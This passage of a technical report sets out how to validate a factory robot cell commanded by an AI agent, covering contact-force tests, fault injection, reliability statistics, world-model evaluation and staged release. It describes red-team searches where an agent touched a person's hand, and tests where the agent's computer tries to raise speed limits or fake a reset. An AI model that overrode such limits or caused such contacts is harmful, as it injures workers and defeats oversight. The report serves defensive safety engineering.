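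2. The program runs a short scene and estimates the contact force with a formula such as the one in ISO/TS 15066.
3. It scores the scene by how close the force comes to the limit for that part of the body.
4. It keeps the scenes with the highest scores, varies them slightly and runs them again.

The search might find a case where the assembler reaches under the raised arm for a dropped casting just as the arm folds. The gripper hardly moves, but the elbow comes down and traps her wrist against the rim of a bin. A tester who watched only the gripper would probably miss this.

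A search that finds no hazard doesn't show that the cell is safe. Plahl and colleagues write that simulation tools for risk assessment often lack realism, because their models are simplified and they represent sensors poorly. Human behaviour is also too complex to simulate a whole work process in practice. In *Design, Validation, and Metrological Limits of Biofidelic Instrumentation in PFL Collaborative Robotics*, a review of 68 studies, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) report that ISO 10218-2:2025 permits simulation for finding possible contact points but requires physical measurements to check the limits. They regard this as a limitation of the standard, but the requirement seems reasonable as long as the standard's own formula can underestimate the force.

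The simulated search passes if the integrator has a ranked list of contacts that covers every reachable part of the body and every surface that could trap a body part. The integrator also measures some contacts that the simulation ranked as mild. If any reading is higher than predicted, the integrator corrects the model and repeats the search.

The result of the search depends on the safety envelope, the tool and the objects, but not on the agent's weights, so it remains valid for a new version of the agent if nothing else changes.

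### Measuring force and pressure

The measuring device imitates a part of the body. Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont (2022), in *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices*, describe its main parts:

- A layer of rubber or foam represents the skin and soft tissue.
- A spring behind it gives the device the stiffness of the chosen body region, such as 75 N/mm for the hand.
- A force sensor records the force at least 1,000 times a second, and a filter removes vibrations above 100 Hz.
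- A pressure-sensitive film shows how the force spreads over the contact area. Some testers use an electronic pressure sensor instead.

The tester fixes the device where the contact could happen and drives the robot into it. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* describes a similar test at a speed that reflects either normal use or the worst case. When an AI agent controls the robot, only the worst-case speed is suitable.

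The tester compares the impact peak and any lasting clamping force with the limits for that part of the body. In the example cell, the stricter limit of 140 N for a trapped hand also applies to the peak.

#### The load in the gripper

The example arm moves at 110 mm per second in the last 10 cm above the tray and the bins. In the contact model, the peak force on a trapped hand at that speed is 117 N with an empty gripper, 135 N with a casting and 144 N with the arm's full rated load. A test with an empty gripper would therefore pass comfortably, even though the full load exceeds the limit. The scale in the wrist is supposed to make the arm put a load that heavy back, but it isn't a safety function, so the test should include the full load.

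The reading is also uncertain. Hartmann and colleagues' review cites a standard uncertainty of 15 N for strain-gauge force sensors and up to 10% for pressure films. The integrator could therefore accept a reading of no more than 125 N, which means lowering the speed to about 95 mm per second. The slower speed adds about 0.14 seconds to each of the two slow stretches, above the bin and above the tray, or about 0.3 seconds per casting.

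#### A reading that passes on force and fails on pressure

Suppose the arm now presses a casting onto the device at 95 mm per second. The force sensor shows a peak of 116 N, which passes. But the film shows that nearly all of this force went through a raised rib 10 mm long and 3 mm wide, an area of 0.3 cm². The contact fails because the average pressure on the rib is about 390 N/cm², while the clamping limits for the hand range from 190 to 300 N/cm².

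Slowing the arm further would help, but it would have to move at less than 50 mm per second. A better fix would be to cover the rib with a padded gripper and repeat the test. If the agent can also pick up the casting with the rib exposed, the gripper has to prevent that grip.

#### Free impacts

A fixed device suits a hand trapped against the tray, but it reads too high for a body part that can move away. In that case, testers can mount the device on a pendulum or correct the reading. In the contact model, the corrected force is the reading multiplied by √(B/(M + B)), where B is the mass of the body part and M is the robot's effective mass. When the arm carries a casting at 250 mm per second, a fixed device with the chest's stiffness would read about 177 N, which corresponds to about 144 N on a free chest. Hartmann and colleagues point out that such a correction allows for inertia but not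 for how real tissue deforms.

#### Repeats

Impact force can vary widely between tests at the same speed, so a single reading is weak evidence that the cell stays within its force limit. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports 60 impacts at 400 mm per second, with an average force of 98 ± 44 N against a limit of 140 N. It attributes the spread partly to the measuring device, which reacts differently if the robot hits it off-centre, and partly to the exact timing of the stop command. The researchers had also added foam to the device, and they estimate that the force would have been 117 ± 53 N without it.

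The researchers call their method safe because its two force estimates, 175 and 210 N, are both above the measured average, but individual impacts can exceed the limit even when the average is below it. If the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations and the readings follow a normal distribution, about one in six impacts exceeded 140 N, and about one in three would have without the foam. The integrator should therefore judge a contact by its highest valid reading and find out why the readings differ before discarding any.

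The cell passes this test if, at every point on the list, the highest of at least ten readings is below both the force limit and the pressure limit by more than the measurement error.

### How far readings differ between devices and laboratories

For years, testers had limits for contact forces and pressures but no common way to measure them. Rathmair, Haspl and Hofbaur (2021) therefore proposed three rounds of comparison between laboratories in *Proficiency Testing for Contact Force Evaluation in Collaborative Robot Systems*. ISO/PAS 5672, published in November 2023, specifies how to measure and analyse these forces and pressures and what characteristics the measuring device must have (ISO, 2023). It was developed from the measuring annex in the draft of ISO 10218-2 (Sirris, *Testing pressure and force in collaborative robot applications*).

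According to ISO's summary, the specification does not prescribe a particular device design or explain how to identify contact hazards. Two laboratories can therefore follow it and still choose different devices and measuring points.

The evidence is mixed on how much force readings differ between measuring devices. Zimmermann and colleagues, at the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, compared three commercial devices on a linear motor and a pendulum. The peak forces differed by only 5% on average, although one device oscillated. The study did not compare the pressure equipment. Hartmann and colleagues' review, by contrast, reports that comparisons often found differences of hundreds of newtons.

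The test conditions may explain part of this gap. A linear motor hits every device in the same way, while a robot may hit a device off-centre or on a less rigid stand. In *Analysis of interlaboratory safety related tests*, Scibilia and Valori studied how much results vary when laboratories perform the same test under slightly different conditions. The review cites their work as evidence that even small differences in the stand's rigidity can change the result considerably. Results in individual tests may also differ by more than the 5% average.

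Pressure readings need the most caution. The review describes some films that bulge around sharp or curved tools and show pressures that would not occur on skin, and others that reach the top of their range. When a film shows its maximum value, the actual pressure may be higher, so the tester has to repeat the run with a higher-range film.

Measurements in the finished cell are still necessary despite these problems. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports measurements of 2,250 collisions with three robots, using different padding, stop settings, directions and speeds. It concludes that measurement on site is indispensable because these factors interact. An integrator whose result is close to the limit should have a second laboratory repeat the measurement or, more cheaply, slow the arm down.

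### Injecting faults

All the tests so far rely on the equipment working. The integrator now switches off the safety filter, because the envelope must hold without it, and breaks parts of the equipment on purpose.

| Fault | How to cause it | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Broken scanner channel | Disconnect one of the scanner's two output wires while the arm moves | The arm stops, and reset has no effect until someone repairs the wire |
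| Stuck scanner channel | Hold one channel at its "clear" signal and put the cylinder in the inner zone | The other channel stops the arm, and the controller reports the fault |
| Lost network | Unplug the agent's computer while the arm carries a casting | The arm comes to rest within its limits and keeps hold of the casting |
| Frozen agent | Halt the agent's program; then repeat its last command endlessly; then feed it an old camera image | The limits hold, and the cylinder still triggers the slowdown and the stop |
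| Absurd commands | Replace the agent with a program that sends extreme targets at the full rate | Every function in the list reacts within its time |
| Wrong load | Tell the arm that the gripper is empty while it holds 10 kg | The controller rejects the setting, or the arm still stops within the permitted distance |
| Attempts to change limits | From the agent's computer, try to raise the speed limit, select the fast set and imitate a reset | Nothing changes, and the checksum stays the same |

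If the safety devices share a network, the integrator also has to interrupt that network. The arm must then stop within the configured time-out.

The test with absurd commands carries out the earlier thought experiment about an agent that always sends the worst command. The substitute program should send targets inside the assembler's space, targets that jump between opposite ends of the workspace, values that aren't numbers, and commands to open the gripper during every movement. At 200 commands a second, it sends 720,000 in an hour.

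The test can reveal a movement that no limit covers. For example, an integrator may have set a speed limit for the gripper but none for the elbow. The substitute program will soon swing the elbow outwards quickly, which the agent might never do. The number of commands does not make the test convincing, because the safety controller never receives them.

The cell passes only if the envelope holds in every run. A single breach, even after 700,000 harmless commands, shows that a limit is missing or does not work. The integrator then has to correct the cause and repeat every test that the correction could affect.

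The tests of the agent cover how well it recovers from these faults. The arm can pass the safety function tests even if it stops partway through its task or needs a person to restart it.

### Who signs and what the file contains

Someone who did not design the safety functions should run the tests, because designers tend to test the cases they had in mind. That person signs the test reports. In the EU, the integrator then signs the declaration of conformity. A laboratory that measured the contact forces is responsible only for its measurements. The US has no equivalent declaration for the whole cell, so a factory there should not accept the cell without the signed test reports.

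In the EU, the maker must keep a technical file and show it to the authorities on request, for ten years under the Machinery Regulation. The file for the example cell should contain:

- the risk assessment, drawings and circuit diagrams
- the list of safety functions with their failure-rate calculations and component certificates
- the approved settings, their checksum and the software version of the safety controller
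- the raw data from the timing and stopping tests, including failed runs
- the force curves and pressure images, with the pose, speed, load, spring, damping material and calibration date for each
- the simulation model, the ranked list of contacts and the reasons for choosing the measuring points
- the log of injected faults
- the version of the agent that was installed during the tests

The user's handbook has to repeat some of this. Hartmann and colleagues list the performance level, inputs, outputs, response time and settings of each safety function. For cells that permit contact, they add the effective masses, contact areas and body limits. They expect the new measurements and paperwork to raise the cost of even simple cells, which may lead some factories to put up a fence instead. A fence would often be the better choice where nobody needs to reach into the robot's space.

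When a test file is inadequate, the tests were often run under easier conditions than production. If the gripper is empty, the arm is lighter and the test leaves out the edges of the castings it will carry. Tests along the planned path miss other poses that the agent may choose later. Tests run before the layout is final miss later additions, such as a shelf above the tray that the arm could trap a hand against.

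## Testing the agent and approving changes to it

The tests on the finished cell show that the envelope holds regardless of which program commands the arm. Tests of the agent itself are needed to show whether it can do the job, how often it runs into the envelope's limits, and whether the next version is worse. But no practical test can show that the agent would be safe beside the assembler without the envelope.

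### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose an agent fails dangerously at random, at an average rate of r per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without a dangerous failure is e^(−rn), which drops to 5% when rn is about 3. An assessor who has observed n hours without a dangerous failure can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n per hour. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that 95% confidence here means that if the true rate were above 3/n, the chance of observing no dangerous failures would be at most 5%.

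At the PL d limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours, that means about 3 million hours, or 342 years for one robot running nonstop, the same as for a neural network that recognises people. A thousand robots would need 3,000 hours each, about nine months at 4,000 hours a year. A single dangerous failure during the test raises the total to about 4.7 million hours. Even an agent with a third of the permitted failure rate would have only a 37% chance of getting through 3 million hours without a dangerous failure.

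The assumptions behind this calculation are harder to meet than the required hours. Someone has to notice every dangerous failure, but in the example cell the safety controller stops the arm before a bad command hurts anyone, so nobody sees what the command would have done. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same problem in self-driving cars, where a safe outcome after braking does not prove that the car needed to brake. An assessor has to use recorded data to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, and the answer depends on the model used.

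Hours from different factories can be combined only if the robots do similar work in similar conditions. Three million hours of stacking boxes behind fences would provide almost no evidence about an arm that puts castings down next to someone's hands. The failures also have to be independent. An arm that picks the same castings under the same lamps all year mostly repeats one test, and a thousand robots with the same weights have the same weaknesses. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) works out how little confidence an assessor can justify when test results may be correlated.

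The least realistic assumption is that the model stays the same. If the supplier updates the agent every month, a thousand robots each running 4,000 hours a year collect about 333,000 hours with each version. Even if no failures occur, those hours show only that the failure rate is below about 9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the range for PL b. A single cell updated every three months collects 1,000 hours per version, enough to show only that the rate is below one failure in 333 hours, again if none occur. Automation World's *The Future Of Physical AI Will Be Built On Trust* says more generally that passing a safety assessment does not establish that later versions will behave the same way.

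Two arguments could reduce the hours needed. One is that hours with the old version still count if the new version is at least as good. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) studies this kind of argument for self-driving cars. To use it, the team needs a reason to believe that the update made nothing worse, and it doesn't know this for a retrained neural network.

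The other argument relies on the assessor's confidence before the test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from a limited belief, such as "the failure rate is probably below a certain value", and assumes the worst case consistent with it. If an assessor is 80% confident beforehand that the agent fails less than once in 10 million hours, reaching 95% confidence in the PL d limit takes about 1.7 million hours of testing instead of 3 million. With 90% confidence beforehand, it takes about 830,000 hours.

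Those numbers are still impractical for an agent that changes every few months, and nobody has good grounds for the initial 80%. A researcher who works on such methods concedes in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand. The safety controller's design, component data and development process do provide grounds for initial confidence in it.

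### What agent tests can measure

An agent's ordinary mistakes happen often enough to measure in a test. The example cell now delivers about 225 castings an hour, because the arm weighs each casting and slows to 95 mm per second near the tray and the bins. A test with 1,000 castings therefore takes about four and a half hours. If the agent makes no mistakes in the test, its error rate is probably below 0.3% per casting. An error rate of 0.3% would still mean a mistake about every hour and a half, which is tolerable if the agent misplaces a casting but not if it crushes someone's hand.

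The integrator should measure at least three things:

- How often the agent presses against the envelope. The software filter logs each command it alters and the safety controller logs each protective stop, so the team can count both per 100 castings and find out where in the cell they happen.
- Which instructions lead to trouble. The test should include the unclear, hurried and overheard instructions from the risk assessment, and count both the hazardous plans the agent accepts and the harmless requests it refuses.
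- How the agent copes with change. The team varies the lighting, the objects and the people nearby, one at a time, so that it can identify what caused a drop in performance.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports how well one agent controlled a two-armed robot when the scene changed in four ways. Extra objects on the table had the least effect, a coloured cloth as a new background had more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up had the most. When the researchers asked for an unfamiliar object, the agent often went for a familiar one instead. For the example cell, this suggests spending more test time on new castings than on clutter.

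### Trials on real robots

In the largest recent trial, general-purpose agents were far from dependable enough for factory work. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,699 paired comparisons run at 124 sites in September and October 2026. In each comparison, two agents attempted the same task on the same robot, without extra training for it. The eight agents were five VLAs and three general AI models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. No agent succeeded in more than 13% of attempts in any task category. Success rates fell from 30.7% on the tasks that evaluators rated easiest to 0.4% on the hardest.

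Training on the actual job helped a lot. Nguyen and colleagues trained each VLA on the same 100 demonstrations per task and then tested it 25 times. π0.5 completed 84% of its trials on a single research arm and 93.6% on a two-armed robot. On a Unitree G1 humanoid, however, none of the five VLAs completed any of the five tasks.

A published ranking is a poor guide to which agent to buy. On the single research arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five VLAs without extra training and first with it. The two comparisons used different tasks and starting versions, so training alone may not explain the reversal. The integrator should still test the version that will run in the cell, on the cell's own castings. Some VLAs succeeded 25 times out of 25, but even that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 11%.

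These trials provide little information about danger. Evaluators could stop a run that might damage the robot or an object, and they scored it zero, the same as a run in which the agent achieved nothing. They abandoned two series for safety reasons, one after a single trial and the other after nine. An integrator should count dangerous runs separately, because an agent that fails by standing still is much more suitable for the bench than one that fails by swinging a casting.

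### World models as simulators

*X2Real* (2026) points out that trials on real robots are slow because people have to set up each scene, supervise the robot, judge the result and reset everything. Ordinary physics simulators avoid this but require someone to model each object. Researchers have therefore begun to use learned world models, neural networks that predict the next camera images from the current images and the robot's commands. The agent uses the predicted images to choose its next command, and the model then predicts the images that would follow, so the test can continue without a robot.

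The Google DeepMind team adapted its video model Veo for this purpose and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) recreated the real-world tests of *RoboArena* (2025), which originally ran 4,284 trials at seven universities. Similar comparisons appear in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) and *PrimeSim* (2026).

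| World model | Comparison | Relative performance of agents | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo simulator | Eight versions of one agent, five tasks | Ranked accurately | Too low |
| RoboWorld | Eight agents, 4,186 simulated runs | Correlation of 0.989 with the real ranking scores | Not reported |
| Interactive World Simulator | Four tasks, 20 starting set-ups each | Strong correlation | Slightly too high |
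| Persistent Robot World Models | Three agents, three tasks, 5 real and 11 simulated runs each | Better correlation than an earlier world model | Too high |
| PrimeSim | Eight agents, 300 starting set-ups, compared with a physics simulator | Same order for all eight | Wrong by 2.8 percentage points on average |

World models are useful for choosing between versions of an agent. Their absolute figures are less reliable, and an integrator cannot correct them with a standard factor because some are too low and others too high. PrimeSim's small error was also measured only against another simulator, which may differ from a real robot.

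*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated trials with a few repeats of the same scenes on the real robot. Suppose the agent succeeds in 92% of 10,000 simulated picks, and in 100 paired scenes the real arm's success rate is 4 percentage points lower than the simulated arm's. The corrected estimate is 88%, with a margin that allows for the uncertainty in both numbers. A poor simulator makes the margin wider but doesn't make the result wrong. The small number of real trials limits the precision, though. Even if all 100 pairs agreed, the simulator could still be missing a failure that occurs in up to 3% of real picks.

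None of these correlations measures danger. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) says that a world model should also reproduce an agent's risk profile, but its main measure is the correlation between success rates. The amount of simulated time is also small, since RoboWorld's 4,186 runs of 30 seconds add up to about 35 hours. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggests that it may be feasible to test a complete system sufficiently where a simulation is realistic enough. This may one day be possible for the example cell, because a bench with three bins is much simpler than a road, but only if someone checks the simulator against rare accidents as well as successful picks.

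### Searching for failures automatically

A simulator is most useful for safety when it looks for failures instead of counting successes. The Google DeepMind team's search worked as follows:

1. A language model proposed scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, such as a request to move an object next to a person's hand.
2. Another model kept only scenes whose danger could not be judged from the picture or the request alone.
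3. An image editor added the hazard to a picture of the robot's table.
4. The agent acted in the world model, and people watched the predicted video for unsafe behaviour.

Told "Quick, grab the red block!", the agent moved the gripper to the block and touched the person's hand. In another scene, it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. The team reproduced both failures with props on a real robot.

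This is good evidence that the agent can fail in these ways, but it doesn't show how often it does. The search can also miss failures, because the predicted videos lasted only eight seconds and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere, especially when the gripper touched something small. For the example cell, the integrator could generate scenes with hands in the tray and tools in the bins, then repeat the ones with the worst failures on the real arm, using a dummy in place of a person's hand.

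### A safety case for the example cell

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of a claim, an argument for the claim, and the evidence. A good one also lists defeaters, which are facts that would make the claim false.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The envelope holds | Safety functions enforce it without the agent | Failure-rate calculations, injected faults, signed checksum | Someone has turned the scanner |
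| The limits prevent serious injury | Any contact they allow stays below the force and pressure limits | Measurements with the worst load and pose | A new casting has a sharper edge |
| Hazards that the envelope cannot limit are out of reach | Layout, skill list and gripper exclude them | Inspection of the bench, tests of the skill list | Someone keeps a knife in a bin |
| The agent behaves well | It places castings correctly and rarely needs correction | Agent tests, production records | Stops increase after an update |

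The claims about the envelope, its limits and the excluded hazards support the conclusion that the assembler can work at the bench. The claim that the agent behaves well supports only the decision that the cell is worth running. Suppose an engineer proposes a smaller scanner zone because the agent has worked for six months without trouble. The safety case shows the mistake, because that record is evidence for the claim about the agent's behaviour, which does not support the conclusion that the assembler can work at the bench.

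The two decisions affect each other because frequent stops tempt people to bypass the scanner. The integrator should therefore set a maximum number of stops, even though each stop is safe.

### Releasing the agent in stages

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) points out that only large-scale use can settle whether a self-driving car is safe enough, but such use is hard to justify while its safety is uncertain. The example cell largely avoids this problem because the envelope protects the assembler while the agent is still unproven. A staged release is still worthwhile because it reveals bad behaviour while the consequences are small.

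The gates below are illustrations for the example cell and do not come from any standard. A serious event here is one that could have hurt someone if a protective measure had failed, such as dropping a casting off the bench or carrying away a tool.

| Stage | Conditions | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 10,000 castings with varied light, objects and hands | 95% placed correctly; no hazard found that the envelope, skill list or layout would let through |
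| Fenced running | 300 hours with nobody in reach, at the speeds for an occupied cell | 99% placed correctly; no serious event |
| Reduced speed with people | 100 hours with the assembler present and the arm limited to 125 mm per second | No serious event; no unplanned contact above half the force limit; at most one stop per shift caused by the agent |
| Full speed | 300 hours at up to 250 mm per second beside the assembler and 2 metres per second with the outer zone empty | The same as at reduced speed, followed by ordinary production |

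The tests of the envelope must be complete before the assembler enters the cell, because a serious event could easily occur during the 100 hours at reduced speed and must be harmless if it does. Three hundred hours without such an event show only that they probably happen less than once in 100 hours.

Salako and Muhammad describe a more formal version of this approach for self-driving cars, in which each period of safe operation justifies a limited further period. The same principle applies to the bench, where 300 safe hours are a reason to allow another hundred but not another ten years.

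If the agent fails a gate, the team corrects it and restarts the count. Repeating the same test until the agent passes would make an unsafe agent more likely to be approved. An agent with one serious event per 100 hours has a 5% chance of passing the 300-hour gate once, but a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The file should therefore record every attempt.

The people who take part in the reduced-speed stage should be those who will work in the cell. An engineer who knows what the arm will do next is a poor substitute for an assembler who is concentrating on her own task. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of robots that learn from people's reactions. Ten had fewer than 25 participants, and the five larger ones did not use people representative of the intended users.

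### Which changes reopen which tests

Before production starts, the integrator should decide which tests to repeat after each kind of change to the agent. Otherwise, someone will have to decide when a new version is ready and the production line is waiting, and they will be under pressure to skip tests.

| Change | Tests of the agent | Tests of the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | All, starting in simulation | Compare the checksum and trip each safety function once |
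| Prompt (the standing instructions that accompany each request) | All instruction tests and a day of fenced running | Compare the checksum |
| Skill | The new skill, its exit states and its combination with the old skills | Contact measurements wherever the skill takes the arm somewhere new |
| Gripper or type of casting | Picking and placing, then fenced running | Stopping distance, force, pressure and gripper lock |
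| Layout | Fenced running and changed lighting | Scanner zones, hidden areas and places where the arm could trap a hand |
| Safety settings or safety software | Reduced speed with people, then full speed | All affected functions, with a new signed checksum |

When the agent's weights change, the team has to repeat all the agent tests, because an improvement in one task does not guarantee an improvement in another. In trials by Nguyen and colleagues, one VLA trained on 100 demonstrations of each task opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never put a marker in a holder. The team can shorten some of the repeat tests by running the old and new versions on the same recorded scenes and concentrating on the scenes where the two behave differently.

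The new version can also run in the background, receiving live images and proposing commands while the old version controls the arm. This shows how the two versions' commands differ without risk, but it cannot show where the new version's commands would have led, because the next image shows the result of the old version's command.

Some agents run on the supplier's computers, where the supplier could replace the model without anyone in the factory knowing. The contract should fix the model version and require notice of changes. The factory also needs to keep the last approved version so that it can switch back the same day.

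#### Substantial modifications in EU law

Most agent updates are unlikely to count as substantial modifications under the Machinery Regulation, because they do not change the safety functions or their limits. A new layout might count as one if the bench moves next to an aisle and the cell needs another scanner. Raising the arm's speed beside the assembler from 250 to 500 mm per second would double the impact force in the contact model. If the factory made that change on its own initiative and added a light curtain to compensate, it would probably have to take on the manufacturer's duties.

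The integrator can avoid some doubt by planning for updates in the original risk assessment. If the assessment covers new weights for the same task, castings and envelope, the manufacturer foresaw that kind of update, so it does not count as a substantial modification. A blanket permission for "all future updates" would be much weaker, because nobody can assess the risks of an undefined change.

### Records that reveal drift

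An agent can also start to perform worse without an update, for example because a lamp ages, a supplier changes the finish of the castings, or a new assembler stands on the other side of the tray. The most useful early sign is a rise in protective stops per hour of operation. The factory should also record the cause of each stop, since a trolley in the outer zone and an agent that exceeds the speed limit need different remedies.

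Suppose the cell normally has 20 stops a week. If the stops are independent, 30 or more would occur by chance in about one week in 46, so 30 is a reasonable level at which to investigate. A sudden drop deserves as much attention. A week with no stops would occur by chance about once in 500 million weeks, so it would almost certainly mean that someone had bypassed the scanner. A weekly check with the test cylinder can detect a bypassed scanner even when the count looks normal.

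Records of stops omit the most dangerous failures, in which the scanner fails to detect someone it should have. Salako and Muhammad show that data that do not distinguish false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to be cautious. They suggest recording the software version, the conditions and the sensor data behind each decision, so that someone can later work out which kind of failure occurred.

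The factory therefore needs another source of data on near misses, such as the arm's own measurements. Plahl and colleagues estimate contact forces from the difference between the joint torques the arm measures and those a model of the arm predicts. A log of unexpected forces would show light touches that did not trigger a stop.

Feedback from the assembler is another source of evidence. In a virtual-reality experiment with a moving robot, Coroiu and colleagues found that feedback people gave whenever they chose reflected their sense of safety more accurately than feedback the system asked for. A button at the bench for "that was too close" would probably work better than a questionnaire at the end of the shift, but it will work only if pressing it never counts against her.

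The factory needs to agree in advance on a limit for each record and a response if that limit is exceeded. For example, if the agent causes more than one stop per shift for a week, the cell could return to 125 mm per second until the team finds the cause. After a serious event, the agent would go back to fenced running. If a guard was bypassed, the cell would stop until someone had restored the guard and repeated the scanner tests.
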